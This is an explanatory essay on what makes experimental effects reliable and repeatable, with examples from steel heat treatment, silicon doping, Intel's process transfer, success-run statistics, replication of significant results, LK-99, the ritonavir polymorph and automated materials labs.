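The letters stand for Rockwell hardness. The tester presses a hard tip into the metal and records how far it sinks. The B scale uses a small ball under a load of 100 kg, and the C scale, meant for harder metals, uses a diamond under 150 kg. On MIT's conversion chart, 99 on the B scale is about 22 on the C scale, so the quenched steel was the hardest of the three.

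The furnace-cooled and air-cooled cylinders make a controlled comparison, since they differ only in how fast they cooled. The quenched cylinders also spent an extra hour at 600 °C, so they differ in two respects. That extra hour tempered the steel, which softens martensite, so the quenched cylinders would have been even harder without it. The conclusion that faster cooling gave harder steel therefore still holds.

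Using the same steel throughout mattered because hardness also depends on carbon content. In a 2022 comparison of plain carbon steels, *Microstructural, mechanical, and electrochemical analysis of carbon doped AISI carbon steels*, hardness rose steadily as carbon content increased from 0.19 to 0.54 per cent. Someone who cut each of three cylinders from a different steel could easily mistake the effect of carbon for an effect of cooling.

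The link from structure to properties also needs evidence. Rajput, Ramkumar and Mondal (2020), in *Effect of pearlitic morphology with varying fineness on the cavitation erosion behavior*, cut discs from an Indian railway rail with 0.71 per cent carbon. They heated the discs at 950 °C for fifteen minutes and cooled them in the furnace, in still air, or in front of a table fan. They identified all three as pearlite. The layers were closer together in discs that had cooled faster, with a spacing of 316 nanometres after furnace cooling, 203 after air cooling and 156 after fan cooling. The hardness was 26.4, 41.1 and 63.3 respectively on the C scale.

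The figure for the fan-cooled disc is hard to believe. The MIT chart would make it about 2.7 times as hard as the furnace-cooled one, but when Rajput and colleagues pressed a much finer point into the same steels, they found a difference of only a third. They also saw sharp features in the fan-cooled steel that they interpreted as a harder phase. The order of the discs is therefore probably right, but the size of the last step is doubtful.

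Their most telling piece was the rail as they received it, which they didn't heat at all. It had been hot rolled at the mill and then cooled in air. Its layers were 279 nanometres apart, between the spacings of the furnace-cooled and air-cooled discs, and its hardness of 30.1 also fell between theirs. The chain predicts this, since the hardness went with the structure although the steel had reached that structure by another route. This resembles the freedom Bacon wanted in a rule, because any treatment that gives the right spacing should work.

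Besides changing the spacing, faster cooling shrank the blocks in which the layers run the same way, from 43 to 29 micrometres across, and lowered the ratio of soft ferrite to hard cementite from 3.4 to 2.5. The experiment shows that the cooling rate affects hardness, but not how much each of these changes contributes. Mill met the same difficulty with Iceland spar, a crystal that splits a ray of light in two. He couldn't use the method of difference to find which of its properties was responsible, because nobody had a second crystal that differed from it in only one property. People could only compare all the substances known to split light this way and look for what they had in common, which was that they were all crystalline.

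The Jominy test lets metallurgists study many cooling rates in one piece of steel. The University of Illinois' *Jominy End-Quench* describes heating a bar and hanging it with a jet of water playing on one end. That end cools very fast, the other cools slowly in air, and the steel between them cools at intermediate rates. According to the online teaching resource DoITPoMS, the tester then grinds 0.38 mm off the side to remove steel that has lost carbon, and measures the hardness at regular intervals along the bar. The hardness is high near the jet, where martensite has formed, and lower further along. Because all the measurements come from one bar, differences between batches of steel can't affect the comparison.

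Once people trust the relation between cooling and structure, they can also use it to infer how fast a piece of steel cooled from its structure. This helps with thick plates, because the temperature in the middle is hard to measure during quenching. *Estimation of Cooling Rate of High-Strength Thick Plate Steel during Water Quenching* (2023) estimates how fast the inside of a plate cooled by matching its hardness and structure to those of small samples with known cooling rates.

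### Choosing a steel that forgives mistakes

Students at MIT who quench 1045 steel, a plain carbon steel, have sometimes had puzzling or mixed results, although they all followed the same instructions. To turn entirely into martensite, the steel has to cool below about 540 °C in less than a second. Otherwise the carbon begins to move and a softer structure starts to form. A student who carries the hot metal to the water too slowly, or doesn't stir hard enough, gets a mixture of the two.

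The instructors added another steel, 4140, to the exercise instead of specifying how fast to move and how hard to stir. Lu and colleagues used the same grade under its Japanese name. Its chromium and molybdenum slow the competing reaction so much that students have tens of seconds, rather than one, to cool the steel, and "even novice lab groups" get martensite throughout. At 167 °C a second, steel takes nearly two seconds to fall from 850 °C to 540 °C, which is too slow for 1045 but easily fast enough for 4140.

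One can make an effect repeatable either by controlling the conditions more tightly or by changing the material so that the conditions need less control. Changing the material depends on knowing why the loose conditions did harm. For example, someone who knew only that quenching sometimes fails would have no reason to try adding chromium to the steel.

### One phosphorus atom in fifty million

Silicon needs much finer control than steel. A silicon atom uses all four of its outer electrons to bond with its neighbours, so very few electrons in a pure crystal are free to carry a current. When a phosphorus atom, which has five outer electrons, replaces a silicon atom, four of them form bonds, and the fifth comes loose at room temperature and can move through the crystal. Engineers call the deliberate addition of such atoms doping.

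A cubic centimetre of silicon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. If an engineer adds 10¹⁵ phosphorus atoms, about one atom in 50 million is phosphorus.

The effect on the silicon's resistivity, which measures how strongly a material resists current regardless of the size of the piece, follows in a few steps. Let n be the number of free electrons per cubic centimetre, q the charge on each, and v the average speed at which they drift. The charge that crosses one square centimetre in a second is the current density, J = qnv. The drift speed is proportional to the electric field E that drives the electrons, so v = μE, where μ is the mobility, a measure of how easily they move. This gives J = qnμE. Resistivity, ρ, is the field divided by the current density, so

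ρ = 1/(qnμ)

The charge on an electron is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Each phosphorus atom supplies one electron, so there are 10¹⁵ free electrons per cubic centimetre, and their mobility in lightly doped silicon is about 1,350 cm² per volt-second. Multiplying the three gives a conductivity of about 0.22 per ohm-centimetre. The resistivity is the reciprocal, about 4.6 ohm-centimetres.

In pure silicon, heat alone frees about 10¹⁰ electrons per cubic centimetre. Each leaves a gap, or "hole", that also carries current as neighbouring electrons move into it. The mobilities of electrons and holes add up to about 1,850, so the formula gives a resistivity of roughly 340,000 ohm-centimetres. Many textbooks say 230,000 because they use an older, higher estimate of the number of free electrons. Adding one foreign atom per 50 million silicon atoms therefore makes the silicon conduct more than 70,000 times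 better.

This sensitivity makes silicon useful, but it also makes results hard to repeat, because the same dose of phosphorus can produce different materials depending on the impurities already present. Boron, a common impurity, has only three outer electrons, and each boron atom takes up one of the electrons that phosphorus sets free. If the engineer adds the same 10¹⁵ phosphorus atoms per cubic centimetre to another batch that contains 5 × 10¹⁴ boron atoms per cubic centimetre, half of the free electrons disappear and the resistivity doubles. If the boron equals the phosphorus, the silicon is almost as resistive as if it were pure. If there is more boron than phosphorus, holes carry the current in place of electrons.

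To keep the resistivity within about a tenth of its target, the engineer has to hold stray boron below about 10¹⁴ atoms per cubic centimetre, or one atom in 500 million. Ordinary chemical reagents are far less pure than that.

People used silicon long before they could control its electrical properties. In some early radio receivers, a thin wire called a "cat's whisker" touched a crystal of silicon or a similar mineral, and current passed through the contact more easily in one direction than the other. Only some spots on the crystal worked, so the listener had to search for one. Around 1940, Russell Ohl at Bell Laboratories found that some pieces of silicon passed current more easily in one direction and others in the opposite direction. One ingot contained both kinds of silicon.

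Two metallurgists there, Jack Scaff and Henry Theuerer, traced the difference to minute impurities. As molten silicon freezes, phosphorus tends to stay in the liquid more than boron does, so different impurities can dominate in different parts of one ingot. They identified phosphorus partly by the ingots' smell, since there was too little of it for their chemical analysis to detect.

In the early 1950s William Pfann, also at Bell Laboratories, developed zone refining, which removed impurities using the same behaviour that had caused the trouble. He passed a heater slowly along a bar so that a narrow molten band travelled from one end to the other. Most impurities dissolve more readily in the liquid than in the solid, so the band carried them along, and after several passes he could cut off the end where they had collected. With germanium, a semiconductor related to silicon, he reduced the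 electrically active impurities to about one atom in ten billion. Molten silicon reacts with its containers, so Theuerer and others adapted the process by holding the silicon bar upright and letting surface tension keep the molten band in place.

Engineers had to purify the material before they could add a chosen amount of phosphorus and expect the calculated resistivity. Mill attributes the same procedure to chemists, who first obtain a new substance pure and then introduce other substances one by one.

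Doping also makes silicon's resistivity less sensitive to temperature. In pure silicon near room temperature, the number of loose electrons doubles with roughly every nine degrees of warming, so a slightly warmer room changes the resistivity a great deal. In doped silicon, phosphorus sets the number of loose electrons, and a nine-degree rise changes the resistivity by only a few per cent. As with 4140 steel, the added element means that conditions need less exact control.

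### Why apparatus can be tested and rebuilt

The work on steel and silicon relied on people being able to handle both the material and the equipment around it. Spescha (2026) argues in *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences* that this is the main reason the natural sciences get more precise results than the social sciences. Every experiment depends on assumptions besides the one it tests, for example that the thermometer is accurate and the gas is clean. Philosophers call these auxiliary hypotheses. Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine pointed out that when an experiment goes wrong, the result alone doesn't show which assumption was false. Spescha agrees, but argues that many of the assumptions in a laboratory concern physical objects, so people can find the false ones by other means.

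One way to check equipment is to take it apart and test the pieces separately. Another is calibration, which means trying an instrument on something with known properties. Before Lu and colleagues measured the stress left in their steel after hardening, they used iron powder known to be free of stress to confirm that their X-ray instrument was correctly aligned. The stresses they measured in the steel had an error of 3 to 10 per cent.

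Researchers can also design an experiment to keep a disturbance out, as Lu and colleagues did when they controlled the gas in the furnace. To find out whether something disturbs the result, they can add more of it. Spescha describes physicists who deliberately expose their equipment to heat, noise, vibration or magnetic fields and measure what happens. If one of these changes the reading, they shield the equipment against it. This reveals a relevant condition sooner than waiting for it to vary on its own.

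Finally, experimenters can rebuild their equipment. Ernest Lawrence's first cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, included a kitchen chair, a clothes tree, window glass and sealing wax. Spescha argues that theory seldom provides the design of a reliable instrument. People start with something crude and replace the parts that cause trouble, testing each change with new data from the next run.

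Spescha doesn't claim that this always succeeds. Nobody can test every assumption, since each test relies on further ones, so people have to stop at some point. The largest machines in particle physics cost too much to rebuild whenever something looks wrong, so physicists simulate the changes on a computer, which gives up part of the advantage of physical control. Laboratory biologists have that control and still publish many results that others can't repeat, partly because they often work with very few animals.

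Calibration needs an object that somebody already understands, which limits its use for new materials. In 1940 nobody had a piece of silicon pure enough to serve as that reference, and much of the early work on semiconductors went into making one.

### Carrying a process to another factory

A process that works reliably in one place may not work in another, because the people who developed it may have fixed some conditions without knowing it. Chip makers met this problem on a large scale. Intel develops a new manufacturing process at one site and then moves it to several factories. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and in the 1980s the yield, the share of chips that work, tended to drop when a process moved. One reason was that engineers at the new factory bought different equipment or adjusted the settings as they thought best.

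Chris McDonald, an Intel engineer, describes the company's solution in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* (1998). The new factory copies everything that might affect the process unless copying is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit. An engineer who thinks a plumbing detail can't matter has to copy it anyway.

The engineers then check the copy at four levels. They compare what goes into each machine, such as temperatures and gas flows, and then what the machine does to a test wafer, such as how thick a film it lays down. Next they compare measurements on real products partway through the line, and finally the electrical tests and yield of the finished chips. This order helps them locate a fault. If the gas flows match and the films don't, the difference is probably inside the machine. Once the factories match, none may improve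 the process on its own. Engineers from all the sites decide on changes together, and every factory adopts them.

This is the method of difference run in reverse. If two factories were alike in every respect, their chips would come out alike, so a difference in the chips means that the factories differ somewhere. The sled scientists wanted to know which dozen conditions mattered, but Intel can copy everything and get the same result without finding out. This is quick and safe when each mistake costs millions of dollars. However, the factories also preserve many details that have no effect, and a supplier who stops making an old part can cause a crisis even if the part is irrelevant.

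Some conditions, such as air pressure, also can't be copied from one site to another. Intel's factory at Rio Rancho in New Mexico is about 1,600 metres above sea level, while its main development site in Oregon is close to sea level. For any step that is open to the air, engineers have to work out whether the difference in pressure matters and how to compensate for it. To do that, they need an understanding of the process that they can otherwise do without when copying.

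### Robots that watch for mistakes

Most laboratories can't copy one another's equipment, and many struggle to repeat their own results. In *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery* (2025), Zhang, Ren and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a way to make a laboratory's own results easier to repeat. They had built an automated laboratory called CRESt, in which robots mix ingredients, make small samples and test them. They wanted to find a cheaper catalyst for fuel cells that run on formate, a salt that can serve as a liquid fuel.

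At first, samples made with the same recipe gave different results, which made it very hard for the system to use one experiment to choose the next. The researchers pointed cameras at the equipment and connected them to an AI model that could interpret images and had access to the scientific literature. The model looked for possible causes of the variation, such as a sample a millimetre out of shape or a pipette that had knocked something out of place, and suggested corrections. The researchers adopted some of these, and the results became more consistent. Over three months, the system explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 electrical tests. The best catalyst contained eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium.

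The cameras helped because a written recipe leaves out most of what happens in a laboratory. A chemist who records the temperature and ingredients won't usually record that a sample was slightly crooked. But a model that detects a crooked sample has found only a possible cause of the scatter in the results. To learn whether crookedness matters, somebody has to straighten the samples, keep everything else the same, and see whether the scatter shrinks. The researchers still did most of this debugging themselves. All the work took place in one laboratory with one set of robots, so it improved repeatability there but didn't show whether the recipe would give the same catalyst in another laboratory.

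## How often must an effect recur to count as reliable?

CRESt's samples became more consistent, but that alone does not make them reliable. Unlike Bacon's "infallibly", "reliably" allows some failures, so anyone who uses the word has to say how many.

### Popper's rule and Fisher's tea

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science", so a few stray observations are not enough to refute a theory. He argued that scientists should reject a theory only when they find a reproducible effect that contradicts it, meaning one that anyone can regularly obtain by carrying out the experiment as prescribed. Someone must describe that effect in a separate hypothesis, and the hypothesis must survive tests.

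Popper did not specify how many times an effect must recur to count as recurring "regularly". He also had no general way to settle a dispute over whether an effect had appeared. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, researchers can repeat a disputed experiment, but critics can dispute each repetition on the same grounds, and this can continue indefinitely. Popper accepted that people have to stop testing at some point.

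The statistician Ronald Fisher came closer to giving a number. Fisher (1956), in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, a reprint from his 1935 book on experimental design, imagines a lady who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter makes four cups each way, serves them in random order and asks her to sort them. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone guessing would sort them all correctly one time in 70. Fisher follows the convention of ignoring any result that chance would produce 5 per cent of the time or more. Sorting every cup correctly meets this standard, which statisticians call significance, but misplacing one cup of each kind does not, because guessing does at least that well 17 times in 70.

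Fisher adds that no single experiment is enough, however striking, because one-in-70 events do happen. He calls a phenomenon experimentally demonstrable when we can conduct an experiment "which will rarely fail to give us a statistically significant result", but he doesn't say how rarely it may fail.

His standard also applies to the whole experiment rather than to each appearance of the effect. Fisher points out that if the lady repeated the eight-cup test ten times and got two perfect scores, the result would be significant, as long as the experimenter also counted the eight failures. Suppose her ability is real but gives her a perfect score in only one sitting out of five. An experiment with thirty sittings and a pass mark of three perfect scores would detect it about 96 per cent of the time, while a guesser would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. Her ability is therefore demonstrable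 in Fisher's sense, although she fails at most sittings.

### Counting successes in a row

Engineers often need the stricter kind of reliability, in which the effect seldom fails. A smith who wants to claim that his way of hardening steel works at least 95 per cent of the time can test this by checking for an unbroken run of successes.

Let R be the chance of success on each try. If the tries don't influence one another, the chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. The smith wants a run so long that a procedure with a reliability of only R would seldom produce it. If he accepts a 5 per cent risk of being fooled, his confidence, C, is 95 per cent, and he needs Rⁿ to be no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

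n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so the test requires 59 successes and no failures. Quality Digest, a magazine for quality engineers, gives the same figure, and lists 22 successes for 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence.

| Successes in a row | Reliability the smith can claim with 95% confidence |
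|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

One success shows that an effect is possible but gives almost no information about how often it will recur. Three successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability, since a procedure that works only half the time will produce them one time in eight. No run of successes is long enough to establish Bacon's "infallibly", because a procedure that occasionally fails could produce the same run.

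Confidence of 95 per cent means that if the procedure were less than 95 per cent reliable, a run of 59 successes would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that the claim is true, which can only be calculated by starting with some assumption about how reliable the procedure might be. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) treats every reliability between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely before testing, which lowers the number of successes needed only from 59 to 58.

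The smith has to decide on 59 tries in advance and count all of them. If he keeps going until he gets an unbroken run of 59, even a poor procedure will eventually produce one. If he allows himself one failure, he needs 93 tries to make the same claim. Like the sled runs in a single valley, 59 bars cut from one rod and quenched in one tank on one morning support a claim only about that rod, tank and morning.

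### Agreement within and between laboratories

Many effects aren't simply present or absent. A hardness test, for example, gives a number, so its reliability depends on how closely repeated results agree. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) publishes the usual definitions. It defines repeatability as agreement between results when one operator applies the same method to identical items, in the same place, with the same equipment and within a short time. It defines reproducibility as agreement when the method and items are the same but the places, operators and equipment differ. These are the two extremes, since nearly everything that could disturb the result stays fixed in the first case and can vary in the second.

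To measure both, an organiser sends samples of one material to several laboratories, and each tests it several times. In ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2019), a "laboratory" is a combination of operator, equipment and site, so one building can supply several. Each reading, y, is the sum of three parts:

y = m + B + e

Here m is the average over all laboratories, B is the amount by which one laboratory tends to read high or low, and e is the random error in each reading. Since B and e vary independently, their variances (a measure of spread) add up:

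s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

The repeatability variance, s_r², measures the spread within a laboratory, and the between-laboratory variance, s_L², measures the spread of B. Their sum is the reproducibility variance, s_R².

The following hardness readings, on the Rockwell C scale, are invented. Three laboratories have each tested the same steel three times.

| Laboratory | Readings (invented) | Average | Variance |
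|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49, 50, 51 | 50 | 1 |
| B | 52, 54, 56 | 54 | 4 |
| C | 50, 52, 54 | 52 | 4 |

The repeatability variance is the average of the last column, so s_r² = 3. The three laboratory averages have a variance of 4, but part of that comes from random error, which would make the averages differ even if the laboratories were identical. With three readings per laboratory, that part is 3/3 = 1. Subtracting it leaves s_L² = 3, and adding s_r² gives s_R² = 6.

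The square roots are standard deviations, about 1.7 points within a laboratory and 2.4 across laboratories. Two readings should differ by less than about 2.8 standard deviations 95 per cent of the time. Two readings from one laboratory should therefore agree to within about 5 points, and two from different laboratories to within about 7. If a buyer's reading is 6 points below the seller's, the difference doesn't yet show that the seller sent softer steel. (Three laboratories are too few for a good estimate, and a real study would use more.)

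A laboratory working alone, as CRESt did, can't measure s_L², because its B is the same in every reading. Agreement between laboratories doesn't guarantee a correct result either, since all three would agree on a wrong value if they had calibrated their machines on the same faulty block.

Whether the method is reliable also depends on how much error the user can accept. If readings follow a bell curve, about 99 per cent of single readings in the example would fall within 6 points of the overall average, but only 59 per cent within 2 points.

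### A thousand steps

A process can fail most of the time even if each of its steps almost never fails. If a process has 1,000 steps, each step works 99.9 per cent of the time, and one failure ruins the product, the chance of success is about 37 per cent (0.999^1000).

For the whole process to work 95 per cent of the time, each step can fail only about once in 19,500 tries. By the success-run formula, an engineer would need about 58,400 successes in a row to establish this for a single step with 95 per cent confidence. Running the whole process 59 times without a failure would support, with the same confidence, the claim that it works at least 95 per cent of the time, but if a run failed, the test would not show which step had failed.

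Checking the work between steps helps much more than making each step slightly better. Suppose an inspector catches every failure and the maker can retry the failed step once. The step then spoils the product only if it fails twice, which happens one time in a million if the two failures are independent. The whole process succeeds about 99.9 per cent of the time, although each attempt at a step is no more reliable than before.

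### Why a significant result is weaker evidence

Researchers who study people or animals seldom see an effect in every case, so they usually report whether a difference between averages is significant. They calculate a p-value, which is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as theirs if the supposed cause had no effect. By Fisher's convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. That threshold controls how often chance alone will look like an effect, but researchers can't tell from it how often a real effect will show up again.

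An estimate with a p-value of exactly 0.05 is 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error measures how much estimates vary from one study to the next. If the true effect equals this estimate, a second study with the same number of subjects is equally likely to produce an estimate above or below it. Because the true effect is right at the threshold for significance, the second study is significant only half the time.

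A repetition of a barely significant result usually has less than an even chance of being significant, because the true effect is often smaller than the original estimate. Studies of small effects reach the threshold mostly when chance pushes the estimate up, an exaggeration economists call the winner's curse. *How large should the next study be?* (van Zwet and Goodman, 2022) uses more than 40,000 medical trials to estimate that an exact repetition of a result with a p-value of 0.05 has less than a 30 per cent chance of being significant. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) puts the chance between 10 and 25 per cent in experimental economics, psychology and social science. In experimental economics, the strongest of the three, the original p-value had to be below 0.00006 for a repetition of the same size to have an 80 per cent chance of success.

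Journals prefer significant results, but Vu and Faridani show that this can't explain the low chances. The preference changes how many findings with a given p-value reach print, but not the size of the true effects behind them. The studies are too small for the effects they are meant to detect. Medical researchers usually plan trials to have an 80 or 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect they expect, which would be one way to put a number on Fisher's "rarely fail". But van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, estimated from 23,551 trials that the great majority had a much lower chance of detecting the true effects.

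The statistician Stephen Senn thinks people worry too much about these numbers. In *A comment on replication, p-values and evidence* (2002), he accepts the calculation that gives a replication probability of one-half but calls that figure desirable. If one significant result made the next almost certain, he argues, a result that researchers merely expected would count for nearly as much as one they had obtained. The philosopher Deborah Mayo republished his letter on her blog, Error Statistics, in *Modest replication probabilities of p-values* (2025). She recalls his comparison with a defence lawyer who has one witness, says he could have found another, and asks the court to count two.

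Senn also points out that a long series of trials would be convincing even if only half were significant. If a treatment did nothing, ten or more of twenty trials would be significant by chance only about once in 90 million series. Vu and Faridani's figures likewise suggest that one failed repetition is weak evidence against an effect. They estimate that a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16 per cent chance of reflecting an effect close to zero. A successful repetition of the same size lowers this to 2 per cent, while a failed one raises it only to 21 per cent.

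Senn's argument is about whether an effect exists, while Bacon's criterion is about whether anyone can produce it at will. A significant result is mainly evidence that the effect exists. The chance of another significant result depends partly on the size of the next study. If the true effect equals an estimate that just reached the threshold, a second study of the same size will be significant about half the time, and one with four times as many subjects about 97 per cent of the time, although the effect is no stronger.

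### Reliable enough for what?

How often an effect must recur to count as reliable depends on what people need it for. Brakes that work 99.9 per cent of the time would fail about once every twenty days for a driver who brakes fifty times a day, but a chemist would be delighted with a reaction that worked as often. A biologist who needs one living cell with a new genome can accept a procedure that fails in nearly every cell, provided she can identify one in which it worked.

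An average can also recur dependably when individual outcomes don't. Suppose half of all patients recover from an illness without treatment and 60 per cent recover with a certain drug. A doctor can't promise any patient a recovery, and when one recovers, she can't tell whether the drug was responsible. Trials with 100 patients in each group would show a significant difference only about 30 per cent of the time, but trials with 1,000 in each group would show one more than 99 per cent of the time. A health service that gave the drug to 10,000 patients could expect about 1,000 extra recoveries. The health service therefore has the power to produce an effect, but that kind of power would be of little use to Bacon's goldsmith, who has a single bar of silver to turn yellow.

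## Why do some laboratory effects fail to recur?

The formula for agreement between laboratories treats their differences as scatter around a common average. That suits hardness readings, where every laboratory measures the same property of the same steel. When one group reports a striking effect and others, following the published method, find no effect or a different one, the formula is little help, and somebody has to work out what happened in the first laboratory.

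### A resistance drop at 105 °C

On 22 July 2023 Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and their colleagues in South Korea announced a material called LK-99, which they believed was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A superconductor carries current with no resistance and expels magnetic fields from its interior. LK-99 was a lead phosphate in which copper had replaced roughly one lead atom in ten. No confirmed superconductor works above about 135 K (−138 °C) at ordinary pressure, but the team thought LK-99 would superconduct up to about 400 K (127 °C).

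Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023) list the evidence in *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*. A video showed a piece of LK-99 partly floating over a magnet. The material seemed to repel magnetic fields strongly. Near 400 K, this repulsion changed abruptly and the material's resistance dropped sharply. The voltage across it also jumped when the current passed a certain level.

The recipe called for powders and a furnace but no high pressure, so other groups could start at once. *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* (2023), which appeared before the end of July, reports one attempt in which a magnet did not float over the sample. X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays bounce off a powder at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, showed that the sample contained LK-99 and some copper sulphide, Cu₂S, which the Korean group's samples had also contained.

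In early August, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9<x<1.1) containing Cu2S*, tested whether this impurity could explain the drop in resistance. They pressed commercial copper sulphide powder into a pellet and cooled it. Between 385.6 K and 381.5 K, its resistivity fell by a factor of more than 2,000, from 13.7 to 0.006 ohm-centimetres, because its atoms rearrange themselves at about that temperature. On a graph scaled to show the higher value, the lower one looks like zero. The Korean group had reported its drop at about 378 K.

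The pellet's resistivity dropped but never reached zero, and it rose slowly as the pellet cooled further. The drop also came about 13 degrees lower during cooling than during warming. This kind of lag is typical of a structural rearrangement but not of the onset of superconductivity, so Zhu and colleagues suggested that the Korean group measure its own samples during both cooling and warming.

Zhu and colleagues also made two versions of LK-99 itself. One contained about 5 per cent copper sulphide and the other about 70 per cent, depending on whether they had heated one of the ingredients in air or in a vacuum. Both showed a jump in resistivity near 370 K, and neither lost its resistance completely.

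Habamahoro and colleagues, at the University of Houston, published the most thorough comparison in November. They made LK-99 by the Korean recipe, LK-99 by another route that left no copper sulphide, and pure copper sulphide. The LK-99 containing copper sulphide showed all the reported signs except floating, though its magnetic response was much weaker than the Korean figure, which exceeded what even a perfect superconductor could produce. Pure copper sulphide showed the same signs. The LK-99 without copper sulphide showed none of them and barely conducted electricity. This is close to Bacon's test for a form, since the signs appeared in every sample that contained copper sulphide and in no others.

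They could also explain the voltage jumps. A thermometer on the sample showed that it warmed as they raised the current, and the jump came when the copper sulphide got hot enough to change its structure. They pointed out that one end of the piece in the video never left the magnet, and that a thin disc of graphite, which is not a superconductor, can float over a suitable arrangement of magnets.

The comparison has a gap, because LK-99 made by a different route might differ from the original in more than its copper sulphide. In *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023), researchers helped to close this gap by washing the copper sulphide out of LK-99 made by the published method. The remaining material was a semiconductor that weakly repelled magnetic fields.

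Puphal, Akbar and colleagues (2023), in *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O*, grew pure crystals from ingredients that contained no sulphur. The crystals were transparent, with a purple-brown tint, and had a resistance of several million ohms. Their magnetic behaviour showed no sign of superconductivity between 2 K and 800 K, and they repelled a magnetic field about 7,000 times more weakly than a superconductor would. The copper was unevenly spread through them, so the experiment doesn't rule out superconductivity in some arrangement of copper that these crystals lacked, but copper sulphide had already explained the only signs that gave reason to expect it.

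Their paper is dated 24 August, less than five weeks after the announcement. By then most specialists considered the matter settled. A few groups kept studying related materials, and one found a similar source of error. In *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials*, Teknowijoyo, Napoletani and colleagues (2026) made four samples under slightly different conditions, and all four showed a magnetic change at low temperature that resembled superconductivity. A stronger magnetic field moved the change to a higher temperature, whereas it should have suppressed superconductivity. The samples consisted mostly of another copper sulphide, CuS, and a pellet of commercial CuS powder behaved the same way.

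In both cases the measurements recurred. People who followed the recipe could get the drop in resistance, and Teknowijoyo and colleagues got their magnetic change every time. But the effect the Korean group thought it had seen did not recur.

### The crystal that Abbott could no longer make

Sometimes an effect is real and correctly described, and still stops occurring. In 1996 Abbott Laboratories began selling ritonavir, an HIV drug, in capsules that held the drug dissolved in a mixture containing alcohol and water. Its chemists knew of only one crystal form of ritonavir, and the company produced about 240 lots of capsules without trouble. But in mid-1998 some capsules failed a routine test of how well the drug dissolves, because ritonavir had crystallised inside them in a form nobody had seen before.

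The new crystals, form II, contain the same molecule as form I, but in a different shape and packed differently. In mixtures of alcohol and water, form II is about a fifth to a quarter as soluble as form I. Once form II was present, the capsules therefore held about four times as much drug as the liquid could keep dissolved.

A crystal form grows much more easily when a speck of it is already present to act as a seed. Before 1998 no speck of form II had reached the capsules, so the drug stayed in solution. Afterwards Abbott's chemists found form II throughout their laboratories and could not reliably make form I. Abbott's plant in Italy was still producing form I, but the company's chemists reported in 2000 that form II appeared there soon after a visit by colleagues who had been working with it.

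The recipe for form I worked only if the building contained no form II. Nobody could have listed this condition, because nobody knew that form II existed. The 240 good lots could not have revealed the condition either, because all of them were made without form II in the building.

Abbott withdrew the capsules, gave patients a liquid version, and in 1999 introduced a new capsule that had to be refrigerated. Its chemists also recovered form I by adding plenty of form I crystals as seeds and changing how they mixed the solvents, a method they could think of only once they understood what had gone wrong. They suspected that the first speck of form II came from a breakdown product of the drug whose molecules have a shape similar to those in form II.

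### One recipe, ten samples

Chemists usually discover an unlisted condition by accident, but they can also search for one by giving the same recipe to several laboratories. Hanna Boström, Bettina Lotsch and colleagues did this in *How Reproducible Is the Synthesis of Zr-Porphyrin Metal-Organic Frameworks?* (2024). A metal-organic framework is a very porous crystal in which carbon-based molecules link clusters of metal atoms. The study covered two frameworks, PCN-222 and PCN-224, which chemists build from the same zirconium clusters and linking molecule.

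Only one of ten samples of PCN-222 was pure and had the right structure. Three samples of PCN-224 were pure, but none had the regular arrangement of linking molecules that the original description requires. One success in ten is too few to estimate the PCN-222 recipe's success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from less than 1 per cent to nearly 45 per cent, and even the higher rate would be poor.

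The same ingredients can form several almost equally stable frameworks, so a small difference in procedure can decide which one appears. The LK-99 made by Zhu and colleagues in Beijing was similarly sensitive. Switching between air and vacuum at one step changed its copper sulphide content from 5 to 70 per cent. But they had varied that step themselves, so they knew what made the difference. When ten samples differ in many small ways at once, comparing them shows that the recipe is incomplete but not what is missing.

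### What did the A-Lab make?

In the framework study, the organisers could tell a right product from a wrong one because they knew what structure to look for. Even this is hard with a compound that nobody has made before.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built the A-Lab, where AI models choose recipes for compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Robots mix the powders, heat them and take X-ray diffraction patterns, and other models identify the products from the patterns. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. They wrote that they knew of no earlier reports of synthesis for 52 of the 58.

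The A-Lab confirmed each product by Rietveld refinement. In this method, a program calculates the diffraction pattern a proposed structure would give, then adjusts the structure's details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The A-Lab counted a target as made if more than half of the powder seemed to consist of it.

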